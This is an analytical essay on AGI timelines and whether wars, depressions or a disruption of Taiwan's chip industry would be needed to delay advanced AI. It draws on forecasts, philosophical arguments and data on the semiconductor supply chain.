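# AI timelines and the survival of human institutions

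## What the question asks and the terms it uses

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach some advanced level, most often the point at which it can do any mental work a human can. Forecasters build timelines from trends in computing power, records of the length of tasks AI systems can complete, and surveys of researchers. All of these inputs depend on working institutions. Companies order chips from factories on another continent, investors pay for data centres years before earning anything back, and universities train the people who do the research. If a war or a depression disrupted this activity, the trends would probably not continue.

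How much should that possibility change a forecast? In one future, human-level AI arrives in 2032 while states and trade carry on much as they do now. In another, a great-power war in the 2030s wrecks the chip industry and ruins the countries that were funding the research, and there is still no human-level AI in 2060. Both futures are coherent, but together they invite two general conclusions that sound alike, even though a person can accept either one and reject the other: that human-level AI can come soon only if institutions survive, and that it can come late only if they fail.

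### AGI, transformative AI and timelines

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, uses similar wording but adds that the system must cost no more than the person would. Other forecasters define AGI differently. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a Forecasting Research Institute survey of AI experts and of people with strong records at predicting world events, counts a system as AGI only if it is on sale, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, uses the term only for AI that can match or beat the best human specialists in nearly every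 kind of mental work.

The wording of the question can change the answer by decades. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports on a survey of 1,580 AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts in late 2024. The researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042, but their 50% date for when every occupation could be automated was 2098. AI Impacts does not know why the gap is so large. The later date leaves 56 more years in which a breakdown could happen.

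Transformative AI means AI whose deployment changes the economy and society on a very large scale. It requires use as well as capability, so a laboratory could build AGI that regulators keep off the market, and AI that falls short of AGI could still transform a great deal. Some of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts seem to expect the latter. On average they gave a 35% chance that AI's impact by 2040 would match or exceed that of agriculture, whereas the panel's median answers on AGI work out at about 20% by 2039. (The comparison is loose, since it sets an average against medians.)

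A timeline is a probability distribution over arrival dates, and a single date leaves out most of that information. In a review of forecasts from around 2022, Epoch AI, a research institute, listed each forecast's probability of arrival by 2030, 2050 and 2100, and the dates at which the cumulative probability reached 10%, 50% and 90%. The 2022 AI Impacts survey had a median of 2059, and the grantmaker Holden Karnofsky's forecast had a median of 2060. On Epoch's extrapolation, though, the survey reached 90% in 2148 and Karnofsky's forecast only in 2241. Two forecasts with nearly the same median can therefore give very different probabilities of a late arrival, or of no arrival at all.

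### Four grades of breakdown

Institutional breakdown means that states, markets, trade or international bodies fail badly enough to interrupt frontier AI development (work on the most capable systems) for years. War, pandemic or financial panic could cause a breakdown, but the term refers to what stops working as a result. People who talk about "collapse" often have quite different losses in mind.

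The mildest grade is a weakening of international bodies. This happens often and has little direct effect on AI. The World Trade Organization's appeals body lost the quorum it needs to hear cases in December 2019, and AI progress sped up in the years that followed. A weak international order could make AGI arrive sooner, since governments would find it harder to agree on a slowdown. On its own, this grade does not meet the definition of breakdown.

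A closed chip trade is more serious. The trade is already partly closed, since the United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. A partial closure may slow one country and leave another in the lead, so it might barely delay the world's first AGI. A full closure, such as one caused by a long blockade of Taiwan, is much less likely, but it would cut off frontier developers everywhere from their main input. It could interrupt their work for years even if most of the world economy kept going.

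The only clear case of a world depression in the past hundred years is that of the 1930s. In another one, AI researchers would still have their knowledge and existing machines, but investors would have far less to spend on new ones. Whether development stopped or only slowed would depend on how deep the depression was and whether governments replaced the lost investment.

In a civilizational collapse, states, industry and higher education fail across most of the world. This has no modern precedent, and it would halt AI development for decades, perhaps permanently.

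Broadly, the more likely grades of breakdown affect AI the least. Two people who put the chance of "breakdown" this century at 50% and 1% may not disagree, if the first means a trade war and the second means the end of industrial society.

### The survival condition and the breakdown condition

T is a fixed date, such as 2060. A means "AGI arrives by T", and B means "an institutional breakdown comes before AGI and before T". If AGI arrived in 2032, a war that caused an institutional breakdown in 2040 would not make B true.

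The survival condition is the claim that A implies not-B: if AGI arrives by T, no breakdown came first. The breakdown condition is the claim that not-A implies B: if AGI has not arrived by T, a breakdown came first. The philosopher David Chalmers defended a relative of the breakdown condition in 2010. Two events that may each happen or not happen give four combinations:

| | No breakdown first (not-B) | Breakdown first (B) |
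|---|---|---|
| **AGI by 2060 (A)** | AGI in 2032, with states and trade intact. Fits both conditions. | Depression in the 2030s, recovery, AGI in 2055. Contradicts the survival condition only. |
| **No AGI by 2060 (not-A)** | States and trade intact, but research stalls or governments forbid the last steps. Contradicts the breakdown condition only. | Great-power war in the 2030s, no AGI in 2060. Fits both conditions. |

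Neither condition implies the other, because each excludes exactly one cell, and not the same one. Even if AGI never follows a breakdown, it may still fail to arrive in a peaceful and prosperous world. If a peaceful and prosperous world always produces AGI by 2060, AGI may also arrive by then after a breakdown.

They are easy to mix up because they are converses. The converse of "A implies not-B" is "not-B implies A", which is logically the same as "not-A implies B". People often make the same mistake outside AI. For example, a living houseplant has had water, but it doesn't follow that a dead one went without, because it may have died of something else.

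A later T makes the survival condition harder to defend and the breakdown condition more plausible. If T is three years away, the survival condition is true almost by definition, because a breakdown is defined as interrupting the work for years, which leaves no time to recover. If T is 2100, the condition is much harder to defend, because a depression in the 2030s would leave six decades for rebuilding. The breakdown condition is weak for an early T, when AGI may fail to appear simply because it is difficult. It becomes stronger the longer capable, well-funded researchers have had to try. Even then, it does not allow for the possibility that AGI cannot be built at all, which Davidson gave an initial weight of 10% in his central estimate.

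People often make a third claim alongside these two, the overtaking claim, which is that AI advances faster than institutions can respond to it. This claim is about relative speed and can be true even if institutions don't break down. Parliaments, courts and markets could all be working well when AGI arrives and still have no law, treaty or safety test ready for it. That future is in the top-left cell, which both conditions allow, so neither condition settles whether the overtaking claim is true.

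### Conditional probability and the two kinds of forecast

Few people hold either condition as a strict law. People usually claim that a breakdown would make AGI by some date *unlikely*, or that AGI is *nearly* certain without a breakdown. Both are claims about conditional probability. P(A | B), read "the probability of A given B", is the share of B's probability in which A also occurs, or P(A and B) divided by P(B).

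Some invented numbers for 2060 will show how it works. Suppose AGI without an earlier breakdown has a probability of 70%, AGI after a breakdown 2%, no AGI and no breakdown 18%, and no AGI after a breakdown 10%. Breakdown first then has a total probability of 12%, and:

- P(A | B) = 2/12, about 17%. A breakdown makes AGI by 2060 unlikely, so the survival condition is roughly right.
- P(A | not-B) = 70/88, about 80%. If institutions hold, AGI by 2060 is likely.
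- P(B | not-A) = 10/28, about 36%. If 2060 comes without AGI, a breakdown is the reason in little more than a third of cases at most.

The last two figures come from the same table. In most futures without AGI, institutions held and AGI still did not arrive, because breakdowns are rare with these numbers. Arguments about breakdown tend to go wrong by starting from the fair premise that AGI is very likely if institutions hold, and falsely concluding that institutions must have failed if AGI has not come.

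A conditional forecast, such as the 80% above, assumes that some event does or does not happen. Metaculus, a forecasting site, runs a live series of them called "Five years after AGI". In October 2026 its forecasters expected the world economy to be growing by about 7.4% a year at that point, though only 35 people had answered. An all-things-considered forecast covers every outcome, including breakdown, weighted by probability. In the invented example it is 70% plus 2%, or 72%, which is eight points below the forecast that assumes no breakdown. The AI Futures Project uses "all-things-considered" differently, to mean a forecaster's final judgement after correcting a model, and its forecasts are conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible.

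Conditional forecasts are also weaker evidence about causes than they seem. In an example from Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the American economy might well be worse in 2027 if the Democrats win the 2026 elections, but perhaps only because a bad economy had already driven voters to them. Breakdown and AGI could share a cause in the same way. If a government went to war because it believed a rival was close to AGI, wars would tend to occur in futures where AGI was near anyway, and P(A | B) would understate how much the war itself had set AI back.

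### Hazard rates

B depends on which event comes first, so a total probability for the century is of limited use. What is needed is a hazard rate: the chance per year that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the hazard rate is a constant h, the chance of getting through T years without the event is (1 − h) multiplied by itself T times. (T here counts the years from now to the date.) Setting that equal to 1 − p, where p is the probability that the event happens at some point in those years, and solving for h gives

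h = 1 − (1 − p)^(1/T)

For example, Davidson's report begins with Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of something that has never yet happened. After 64 years of AI research without AGI, the rule gives a chance of 1/66 for the next year, about 1.5%, and slightly less for each further year of failure. Over the 16 years to 2036, these chances combine to give 20%. With p = 0.20 and T = 16, the formula for h gives 1 − 0.8^(1/16), or about 1.4% a year, which falls between the rule's 1.5% at the start and roughly 1.2% at the end. Dividing 20% by 16 would give 1.25%, which is too low, and the error grows as p does. Davidson thought the 20% was inflated because Laplace's rule starts from even odds of success in the first year. His central estimate for 2036 was 8%.

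The same conversion works for breakdown. A constant rate is a simplification in both cases, because the risk of war rises and falls with politics and the yearly chance of AGI presumably increases as systems improve.

### Where timelines stand in late 2026

Published forecasts now differ by more than twenty years. At the early end, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning roughly that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than do without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Their largest single reason was an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, that the AI company Anthropic is now progressing about twice as fast as it has historically, with perhaps 80% of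 the acceleration due to AI itself.

At the slow end, the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Those figures assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considers 80% likely. Including the other 20% moves the 50% date to between 2050 and 2065. Part of the difference from the fast forecast comes from the institute's definition of AGI, which includes price and commercial availability. The survey's date may also contribute, since it closed in May 2026, months before METR's estimate.

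Recent experience counts against the slow forecast. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of results and found that superforecasters had expected much slower progress than occurred, and AI experts somewhat slower. Naam criticizes the fast forecast in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reporting that the length of real research tasks that AI reliably completes inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than the *AI 2027* scenario implied. The blogger thezvi takes the fast view seriously, but in *Quickly, There's No Time* still puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. The median Metaculus forecast for the first general AI system is November 2030, between the fast and slow forecasts.

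## The argument that only a breakdown could keep advanced AI decades away

People who think only a breakdown could keep AGI decades away usually start with motive. Intelligence is useful for almost everything, so companies and governments have strong reasons to keep building it into machines. If AGI still didn't exist in 2060, that would need explaining, and a catastrophe is the obvious explanation. The best-known versions of this argument come from two philosophers, and both make weaker claims, because one sets no date for AGI and the other says only that it will come within centuries.

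### Two doors

In his 2016 TED talk *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, the philosopher and neuroscientist Sam Harris offers only two possible futures, which he asks the audience to imagine as doors. Behind the first, computer hardware and software stop getting better. He suggests that a nuclear war, a pandemic or an asteroid could cause this, and concludes that "something would have to destroy civilization as we know it". Behind the second, people keep improving their machines until the machines are smarter than people.

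Harris makes three assumptions. The first is that intelligence is information processing in a physical system, so it is not confined to brains. The second is that people will keep improving their machines, because they have diseases to cure and economies to understand. The third is that humans are probably nowhere near the peak of possible intelligence. This last assumption matters only once machines have caught up with people, so the case for AGI itself depends on the first two.

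Harris's first door is a permanent stop to progress in AI. He asks how bad a disaster would have to be to prevent any improvement for generation after generation. Of the four grades of breakdown, only a civilizational collapse might do that. A world depression or a long blockade of Taiwan would not. But AGI can fail to arrive by 2060 without a permanent stop, if progress is just slower than the forecaster expected.

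Harris accepts as much. He says the rate of progress doesn't matter, since any progress will eventually lead to AGI. He also criticizes researchers who find it reassuring that advanced AI may be 50 or 100 years away, on the grounds that nobody knows how long it will take to make such machines safe. He doesn't claim that they have the date wrong. On his account, AGI could arrive in 2110 after a century of peace and steady research. That future lies behind the second door, and it contradicts the breakdown condition for 2060.

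Machines could improve forever without reaching human-level ability, so it isn't true that any progress is enough. Suppose human-level ability scores 100 on some scale, and today's machines score 50. If they gain 20 points in the next decade, and half the previous gain in each decade after that, the gains will add up to only 40 points and the score will never pass 90. To rule this out, Harris would have to assume that the gains don't shrink too quickly.

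### Defeaters

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, is more careful. His first premise is that there will be AI "before long, absent defeaters", where AI means a system at least as intelligent as an average human. He defines "before long" as within centuries, rather than decades, to keep the claim conservative.

A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create further intelligent systems. Chalmers divides defeaters into situational ones, such as disasters and shortages of resources, and motivational ones, where people don't want to build AI or actively prevent others from building it. He keeps the definition narrow on purpose. If a defeater were anything at all that could prevent AI, his premise would say only that AI will come unless something prevents it. Technical difficulty doesn't count as a defeater, because people who cannot work out how to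 build AI have no capacity to exercise. (He admits that the line is blurry. A shortage of resources might mean that circumstances blocked the capacity, or that people never had it.)

Few of these defeaters are institutional breakdowns. If governments agreed to ban AGI and enforced the ban for a century, that would be a defeater, even though their institutions would be working well. Chalmers thought motivational defeaters were the most likely kind.

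His own forecast is a bigger problem for anyone who cites him in support of the breakdown condition. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he gave it a better than even chance before 2100. He thought the main bottleneck was software and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms, so his forecast didn't depend on a war or a depression. The evidence about algorithms has changed a great deal since then, but his premise still allows a wait of centuries.

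In a later reply to 26 commentaries, Chalmers answered a critic who had objected that existing AI was very far from human level. He said the distance might count against human-level AI within years, and perhaps within decades, but did little to count against it within centuries. He also gave a rough schedule, ending around 2300, for brain emulation, which means copying the workings of a brain in software. He expected researchers to simulate individual brain cells and their connections by the end of this century. He allowed another century for whatever else matters inside neurons and in the brain's overall layout, and a third for the body and its surroundings.

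Another commentator, the philosopher Jesse Prinz, suggested that disease, environmental destruction or weapons might wipe out humanity first. Chalmers replied that this might be so, but he was content with a conclusion that held only in the absence of defeaters. Prinz's worry resembles the survival condition, which was already part of the debate over superhuman machines in the 1990s. One fear then was that Western societies, which owe much of their success to a suspicion of authority, might become so suspicious that they distrusted even their best institutions and collapsed before they could build such machines.

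### The argument with a date in it

Let N be the number of further years of uninterrupted work that AGI requires. Harris argues that N is finite, and Chalmers that it is at most a few hundred. For a conclusion about 2050, someone writing in 2026 needs N to be 24 or less, and neither of them offers a reason to believe that. With a premise to fill that gap, the argument for a date T goes as follows:

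1. AGI is feasible.
2. Companies and governments will go on wanting it.
3. If the work continues, current methods or their successors will produce AGI by T.
4. Nothing except an institutional breakdown would stop the work, or slow it enough to miss T.

Therefore, if AGI has not arrived by T, a breakdown came first.

The argument is valid. If T passes without AGI, premise 3 implies that the work did not continue, and premise 4 implies that a breakdown was the reason. Premises 1 and 2 support the other two, since premise 3 would be false if AGI were impossible, and premise 4 would be false if its sponsors lost interest.

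N also determines how bad the breakdown would have to be. If N is 20 and T is 2050, losing more than four years is enough to miss the date. If N is 3, the interruption has to last more than 21 years or destroy so much knowledge and equipment that researchers must repeat earlier work. So people who expect AGI very soon should think that only a severe or immediate breakdown could delay it past 2050. If later forecasts are right, a much smaller disruption could do so.

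### Feasibility and incentive

Chalmers gives two arguments that human-level AI is feasible. The first is that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate it, and that an emulation would behave as intelligently as the original. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, ought to be able to produce it much faster.

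The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the researcher Carl Shulman pointed out a weakness in the argument from evolution. Intelligence may have evolved only through extraordinary luck. Planets without that luck would have nobody to ask the question, so human existence is poor evidence that the process is easy. Chalmers took the point seriously enough to rely mainly on the emulation argument. A critic of that argument has to hold that some part of human thinking depends on a process nobody can copy, and there is little evidence for such a process. Premise 1 is therefore very likely true, although a machine that physics allows may still be too hard for people to build.

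Premise 2 also looks strong, partly because of rivalry between states. When Chalmers discussed these issues with cadets and staff at the US military academy at West Point, the consensus was that the United States would not try to prevent advanced AI, because doing so would only make a foreign power more likely to build it first.

But people can want AGI without being willing to pay for another decade of attempts. Chalmers describes a recurring pattern in the field's history, in which the pioneers of each new method make hopeful predictions, and disappointment and reassessment follow. A long enough disappointment would probably shrink research budgets. A company can also earn a great deal from AI that falls well short of AGI, and it may prefer to improve what it already sells. So the incentive to build AGI will probably persist, but how much funding it attracts depends on how well the research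 is going, which is the subject of premise 3.

### How research could fall short in a working world

The science-fiction writer and computer scientist Vernor Vinge popularized the term "Singularity" for the point at which machines or enhanced people surpass humans in every intellectual respect. In his talk *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) still called it the most likely non-catastrophic outcome for the near future, but he set catastrophes aside as far as he could and asked what else might prevent it.

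Vinge's answer was that people never learn to write the software. Ambitious projects to exploit more powerful hardware fail on a growing scale, until money can no longer hide the failures. Some large automation projects end in disaster, as when a bug in an automatic air traffic system sends a dozen aircraft to the same point at the same time. Customers stop asking for more advanced chips because nobody can make proper use of them, so manufacturers slow their improvements, and progress ends before chips reach any physical limit. Research on new materials also stagnates, partly because researchers lack better computers. Vinge called this period the Age of Failed Dreams and imagined elderly nerds in 2040 asking what had happened to the Singularity.

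No institution breaks down in this story. Customers refuse to pay for something they can't use, and manufacturers respond, which is how markets are meant to work.

Vinge then described three possible futures. In "A Return to MADness", named after the doctrine of mutually assured destruction, environmental stress drives nations back into nuclear confrontation and eventually into war. In "The Golden Age", the population settles at around three billion and humanity enjoys a long peace. In "The Wheel of Time", which Vinge thought most probable, disasters and recoveries follow one another indefinitely.

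In all three futures, AI fails before the disasters come, so the breakdown condition can be met even if the breakdown did not cause the delay. Suppose the software fails by 2040 and a nuclear war follows in 2070. For T = 2100, the condition is met because AGI has not arrived and a breakdown came first, yet AI research had been stuck for thirty years by the time of the war. A later T leaves more time for such a coincidence. To show that the breakdown caused the delay, one would also have to show that AGI would have arrived without it.

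The failures need not be spectacular. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2024) collects evidence that good ideas become harder to find as a field uses up the easy ones. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. Computer chips improved at a steady rate between 1971 and 2014 only because the industry spent far more on research, whose productivity fell by a factor of eighteen. Offsetting that fall required research effort to grow by about 7% a year, which no industry can sustain forever in an economy that grows more slowly.

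Thorstad argues against the idea that AI will improve explosively once it can improve itself, and he grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence. His evidence also bears on progress toward AGI. If AI research follows the usual pattern, progress will slow once spending stops growing fast enough, and spending can stop growing without a crisis. He gives a good example of a dramatic trend that ended without one. A famous 1960 model extrapolated the growth of the time and predicted an infinite world population by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and demographers now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

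AGI may also need ideas that nobody has had yet. Conceptual advances often depend on earlier ones, so ten times as many researchers may not produce them much faster. People who see no remaining obstacle to AGI may not know enough about what is missing. On this view, the median date could easily fall in the 2070s, with a long tail after that. Civilizational collapse would account for part of the tail, and the difficulty of the problem and deliberate restraint would account for the rest.

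In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, the writer Brian Tomasik gives human-level AI a probability of about 75% within roughly 300 years if no major disaster occurs. His examples of major disasters are a sustained collapse of the world economy, a global nuclear war and a large-scale war fought with nanotechnology. His estimate leaves about a 25% chance that human-level AI doesn't arrive within three centuries even without such a disaster, whereas the breakdown condition requires that chance to be zero. The essay dates from the mid-2010s, and progress since then should raise his 75%, but it would have to rise a long way before the remaining chance became negligible, especially for a T much closer than 300 years.

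### A sceptic in 2026, and the results against him

Vinge and Tomasik wrote before large language models, but Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, knows the recent evidence and still thinks transformative AI could take a long time. In *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay in the newsletter of the research group Forethought, he defines transformative AI as systems that could take over the world if they had the wrong goals, and that are doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. This is a higher bar than AGI. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years. He gives it about a one in five chance of arriving in the next five years, and his interval implies about a one in ten chance that it arrives after 2125.

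Ord argues for such a wide range because well-informed people disagree and most of them are individually uncertain too. He cites Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027* and one of the best-known advocates of short timelines. In the forecast that Ord used, Kokotajlo put about 24% of his probability after January 2037. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, had a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. In the longer timelines, Ord writes, a bubble may have burst by 2035 and ruined the leading AI companies, or China may have invaded Taiwan and cut the West off from its biggest source of chips. He offers these as ways the world might have changed by the time AI arrives, and his median of 2038 does not depend on them.

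In an interview with Robert Wiblin (2026), host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Ord gave some technical reasons for doubt. He thinks much depends on whether the rest of the work is "hill climbing", in which researchers make a small change, see whether it helps and repeat. Current models may be able to do that. If progress instead requires rare creative ideas, such as building intelligence from networks of simple units, he thinks models haven't yet shown they can produce them.

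Ord also doubts that a very intelligent system could change the economy immediately, because it might resemble a brilliant graduate who has never held a job. A chief executive learns from living through business cycles and watching competitors make bad bets, and even a million copies of a system cannot experience events that haven't happened yet. Ord estimates that the need for experience could add six months to twenty years, depending on the job. This delay affects transformative AI more than AGI, and it could happen without a breakdown.

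The strongest reply to Ord's point about creative ideas comes from mathematics. An AI system disproved a famous conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points by connecting two areas of mathematics that nobody had known were related. This is close to what sceptics had been asking for. Ord told Wiblin that he found the result impressive, but that besides settling conjectures, mathematicians decide which questions are worth asking and sometimes invent whole theories, as Claude Shannon did when he founded information theory. That distinction is reasonable, but it sets a higher standard than most people would have set a few years ago, and sceptics should become less confident each time they raise the standard.

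Opinion among programmers has moved as well. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recounts that the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, "slop" in October 2025 and "alien tools" two months later. One person's change of mind proves little, but it fits METR's estimate that Anthropic is now progressing about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. If that estimate is right, it also weakens the worry about ideas becoming harder to find, since AI systems can add research effort without anyone training more scientists. However, Naam's figures on real research tasks inside OpenAI are evidence against this.

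The remaining doubts are mostly about messy work. Wiblin reports that models still struggle with complex real-world tasks. To measure this, experimenters have put them in charge of simulated vending machines, and of a real café and shop where they deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. Wiblin considers the gap between models' performance on clean and messy work one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI.

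On balance, the 2026 results make premise 3 considerably more plausible for 2060 than it was when Chalmers or Vinge wrote. For 2035 it remains a guess. Ord can't rule out transformative AI within nine months, and if he is wrong about creative ideas, most of the delay he expects could disappear. Even for 2060, premise 3 is only probable. Someone who was 95% sure of it and then saw a peaceful 2060 without AGI would have to conclude that premise 3 was false or that people had chosen to stop.

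### What else could stop the work

If premise 3 is true, the breakdown condition depends entirely on premise 4, and Chalmers's own list of defeaters counts against that premise. Deliberate restraint, which he thought more likely than disaster, generally requires states that can make and enforce rules. Resources could also run short. He pointed out that most feedback loops in nature run down because they exhaust energy or some other input, although he expected foreseeable supplies of energy and money to last well beyond human-level AI.

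The burst bubble that Ord mentions is another possibility. Suppose AI companies earn much less than investors had hoped, the investors withdraw, and frontier development slows for ten years while the rest of the economy carries on. If AGI needed another 20 years of work at the old pace, the slump could easily push it past 2050. Banks, courts and trade would still be working, and the market would have moved money to better uses, as it is supposed to, so this would not be an institutional breakdown, let alone the destruction of civilization.

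Even so, a late AGI would be some evidence of a breakdown. In the invented example for 2060, the absence of AGI raised the probability of a breakdown from 12% to 36%.

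## What AI development needs from working institutions

Under the survival condition, AGI cannot arrive by a given date if a breakdown happens first. Whether this is true depends on how long the breakdown would delay the work. If AGI needs ten more years of work from 2026, and a war in the early 2030s interrupts that work for five, AGI arrives in 2041, still before 2050. For the survival condition to hold for 2050 in this example, every breakdown that might happen would have to delay AGI by more than 14 years.

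The delay from an institutional breakdown depends on what it destroys and how quickly someone can replace what was lost. Frontier developers need advanced chips, money, electricity and skilled staff, and chips would probably take the longest to replace.

### Chips and the trade behind them

No country makes AI chips alone. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) describes a typical supply chain. The American company Nvidia designs the processor, and the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) fabricates it. The memory comes from SK hynix or Samsung in South Korea, or from Micron in the United States. TSMC then joins the processor and memory into one component using a packaging process called CoWoS. Contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai or Wistron assemble the finished systems.

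One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest circuits. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), a sceptical forecast, says each machine is the size of a bus and costs about $200 million. Shipping one takes 40 freight containers, and ASML had built only about 150 by late 2022.

The supply of chips depends on international trade, which needs enforceable contracts, export licences, safe shipping and governments that let engineers cross borders to maintain chipmaking machines. Each stage of production has so few suppliers that the failure of one can stop the rest. Without memory chips, for example, Nvidia couldn't sell its processors.

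Fabrication in Taiwan is the stage with the fewest substitutes. *The Global Microchip Conflict*, from the Indian think tank ORF, puts Taiwan's share of leading-edge chip production at more than 90%. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwanese research firm says TSMC will maintain foundry lead* gives Taiwan 69% and South Korea 31% for 2022, but it counts every process below 10 nanometres. (The nanometre figure is now just a label for a generation of technology, and smaller numbers are newer.) The higher figure is closer for the chips that train and run the leading AI models, virtually all of which come from Taiwan, according to Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025) in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*.

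A new chip factory takes three to five years to build, according to *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. The paper's main example is the chip shortage of 2020–23. Car sales collapsed at the start of the pandemic, so carmakers cancelled their chip orders. Demand recovered sooner than they expected, and chip manufacturers had no capacity left for them. In 2021 alone, the shortage reduced car production by about 11 million vehicles and carmakers' revenue by an estimated $210 billion. Even with that much money at stake, the chip industry needed at least three years to meet the demand. It took this long although cars account for only about a tenth of the chip market and mostly use older chips that are easier to make, and although no war had destroyed any factories.

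### Money, electricity and staff

AI development depends on capital markets for money. TSMC alone budgeted more than $52 billion for capital spending in 2026, according to The Business Times' *TSMC eyes smaller tech gap between US and Taiwan chipmaking fabs*. If investors panicked, AI companies that depend on outside funding would have to cut back first, while Google and Microsoft could continue for a time on profits from their other businesses.

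Money can also return quickly. Chip orders collapsed during the 2008 financial crisis, yet TSMC raised its capital spending from about $1.9 billion that year to about $5.9 billion in 2010. But a panic that stopped construction for two years would delay every unfinished factory by about two years, so developers would still be short of chips after the markets had recovered.

Data centres depend on utilities and grid operators for electricity and on local authorities for permits. In the United States, a typical power project that opened in 2023 had applied for its grid connection almost five years earlier. Companies can sometimes avoid the queue. In 2024, Elon Musk's xAI used mobile gas turbines to help get its first data centre in Memphis running within about four months. For now, chips seem to be the tighter constraint. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* cites TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, who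 told investors that chips, not power, were in short supply. That would change if a breakdown damaged the grid, since a large transformer can take two years or more to arrive even in normal times.

AI developers hire from universities and from abroad, and some train their own staff. An economic depression could scatter AI researchers without destroying what they know, because most of it survives in papers, code and their memories. A war between the United States and China could do more harm, because many researchers in American laboratories are Chinese citizens and the US government might bar them from sensitive work.

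Chipmaking staff would be harder to replace. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* notes that a good part of TSMC's advantage reportedly lies in a small number of engineers who have learned from experience how to get a high share of working chips out of a very difficult process. Other companies would need many years to train an equivalent workforce.

### How a war would stop Taiwan's factories

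Bombardment could destroy the factories, but sabotage or the loss of key staff could also stop them. Yadav and Reason, in a report for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, considered how Taiwan could keep China from taking control of them. They concluded that a threat to blow up the factories would not be very credible, because Taiwan would be destroying the core of its own economy and China wants the island mainly for political reasons. They found it more plausible that Taiwan would secretly damage key equipment as a last resort. Evacuating the most important engineers by sea could also work, but someone would have to identify them and get them out during an invasion. Even if nobody sabotaged the lithography machines, they might stop working within a day without their technicians, because they need constant attention.

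A blockade could have the same effect, since the factories depend on imported fuel, chemicals and spare parts. It would be much easier to reverse, though. If shipping resumed after six months, the buildings and most of the staff would still be there.

Analysts disagree about whether a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would do more damage to AI development in the West or in China. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that the West would suffer much more. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* is less certain, because China also gets much of its computing power from Taiwanese chips and would lose both legal and smuggled imports. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports that in about a third of recent rounds of the strategy game Intelligence Rising, China invaded Taiwan and seized TSMC's factories mainly to gain computing power, which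 set Western AI companies back significantly. Such games show what players expect, but they can't measure how long a real delay would last. The date of the world's first AGI depends less on which side loses more than on how many chips can still be made worldwide.

### What could move elsewhere

*Sustaining U.S. Competitiveness in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, a policy brief from CSET at Georgetown University, points out that one manufacturer's logic chips are not direct substitutes for another's. To move production from TSMC to Samsung, Nvidia would first have to bid for space at Samsung, and Samsung would have to get out of commitments to other customers. Engineers from both companies would then adapt the design to Samsung's manufacturing rules, make new masks (the stencils that carry the circuit pattern) and fix early defects. Samsung could start building enough capacity to match TSMC's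 volumes only after that.

Samsung is the most plausible substitute, and it made Nvidia's gaming chips in 2020. Intel began volume production with its most advanced process in Arizona in late 2025, though it has few outside customers. Both companies use materials and parts from Taiwan, so a war there would probably reduce their output just as demand for it rose.

As more factories make AI chips, there are also fewer others left to convert if a war starts. In early 2023, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* estimated that Nvidia used only about 0.5% of the world's leading-edge wafers, the silicon discs that chips are made on. In theory, the industry could have made about a hundred times as many AI chips if it had stopped making chips for phones and laptops. AI has since taken a much larger share of those wafers. TrendForce (2026), a market research firm, reported in April that TSMC was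 expanding its 3-nanometre capacity to meet AI demand, although it doesn't normally expand a process that has reached its target capacity.

TSMC's own plants in Arizona are the best insurance. The first began commercial production in late 2024, and its yields (the share of chips that work) are comparable to those in Taiwan. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that the second should receive its equipment from late 2026 and the third from September 2027. *TSMC weighs margin hit against long-term AI payoff in US push* (Chen, 2026) reports that in July 2026 TSMC added $100 billion to an existing US commitment of $165 billion, for an eventual 12 factories and a research centre. Donald Trump had just predicted that the United States would take half the chip market. Taiwan's economy minister replied that TSMC had 16 plants under construction or planned in Taiwan,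 including packaging plants, and that America could never match that number (TechNews, *經長：台積電在台灣將建 16 座廠，美國怎麼蓋都達不到*, 2026).

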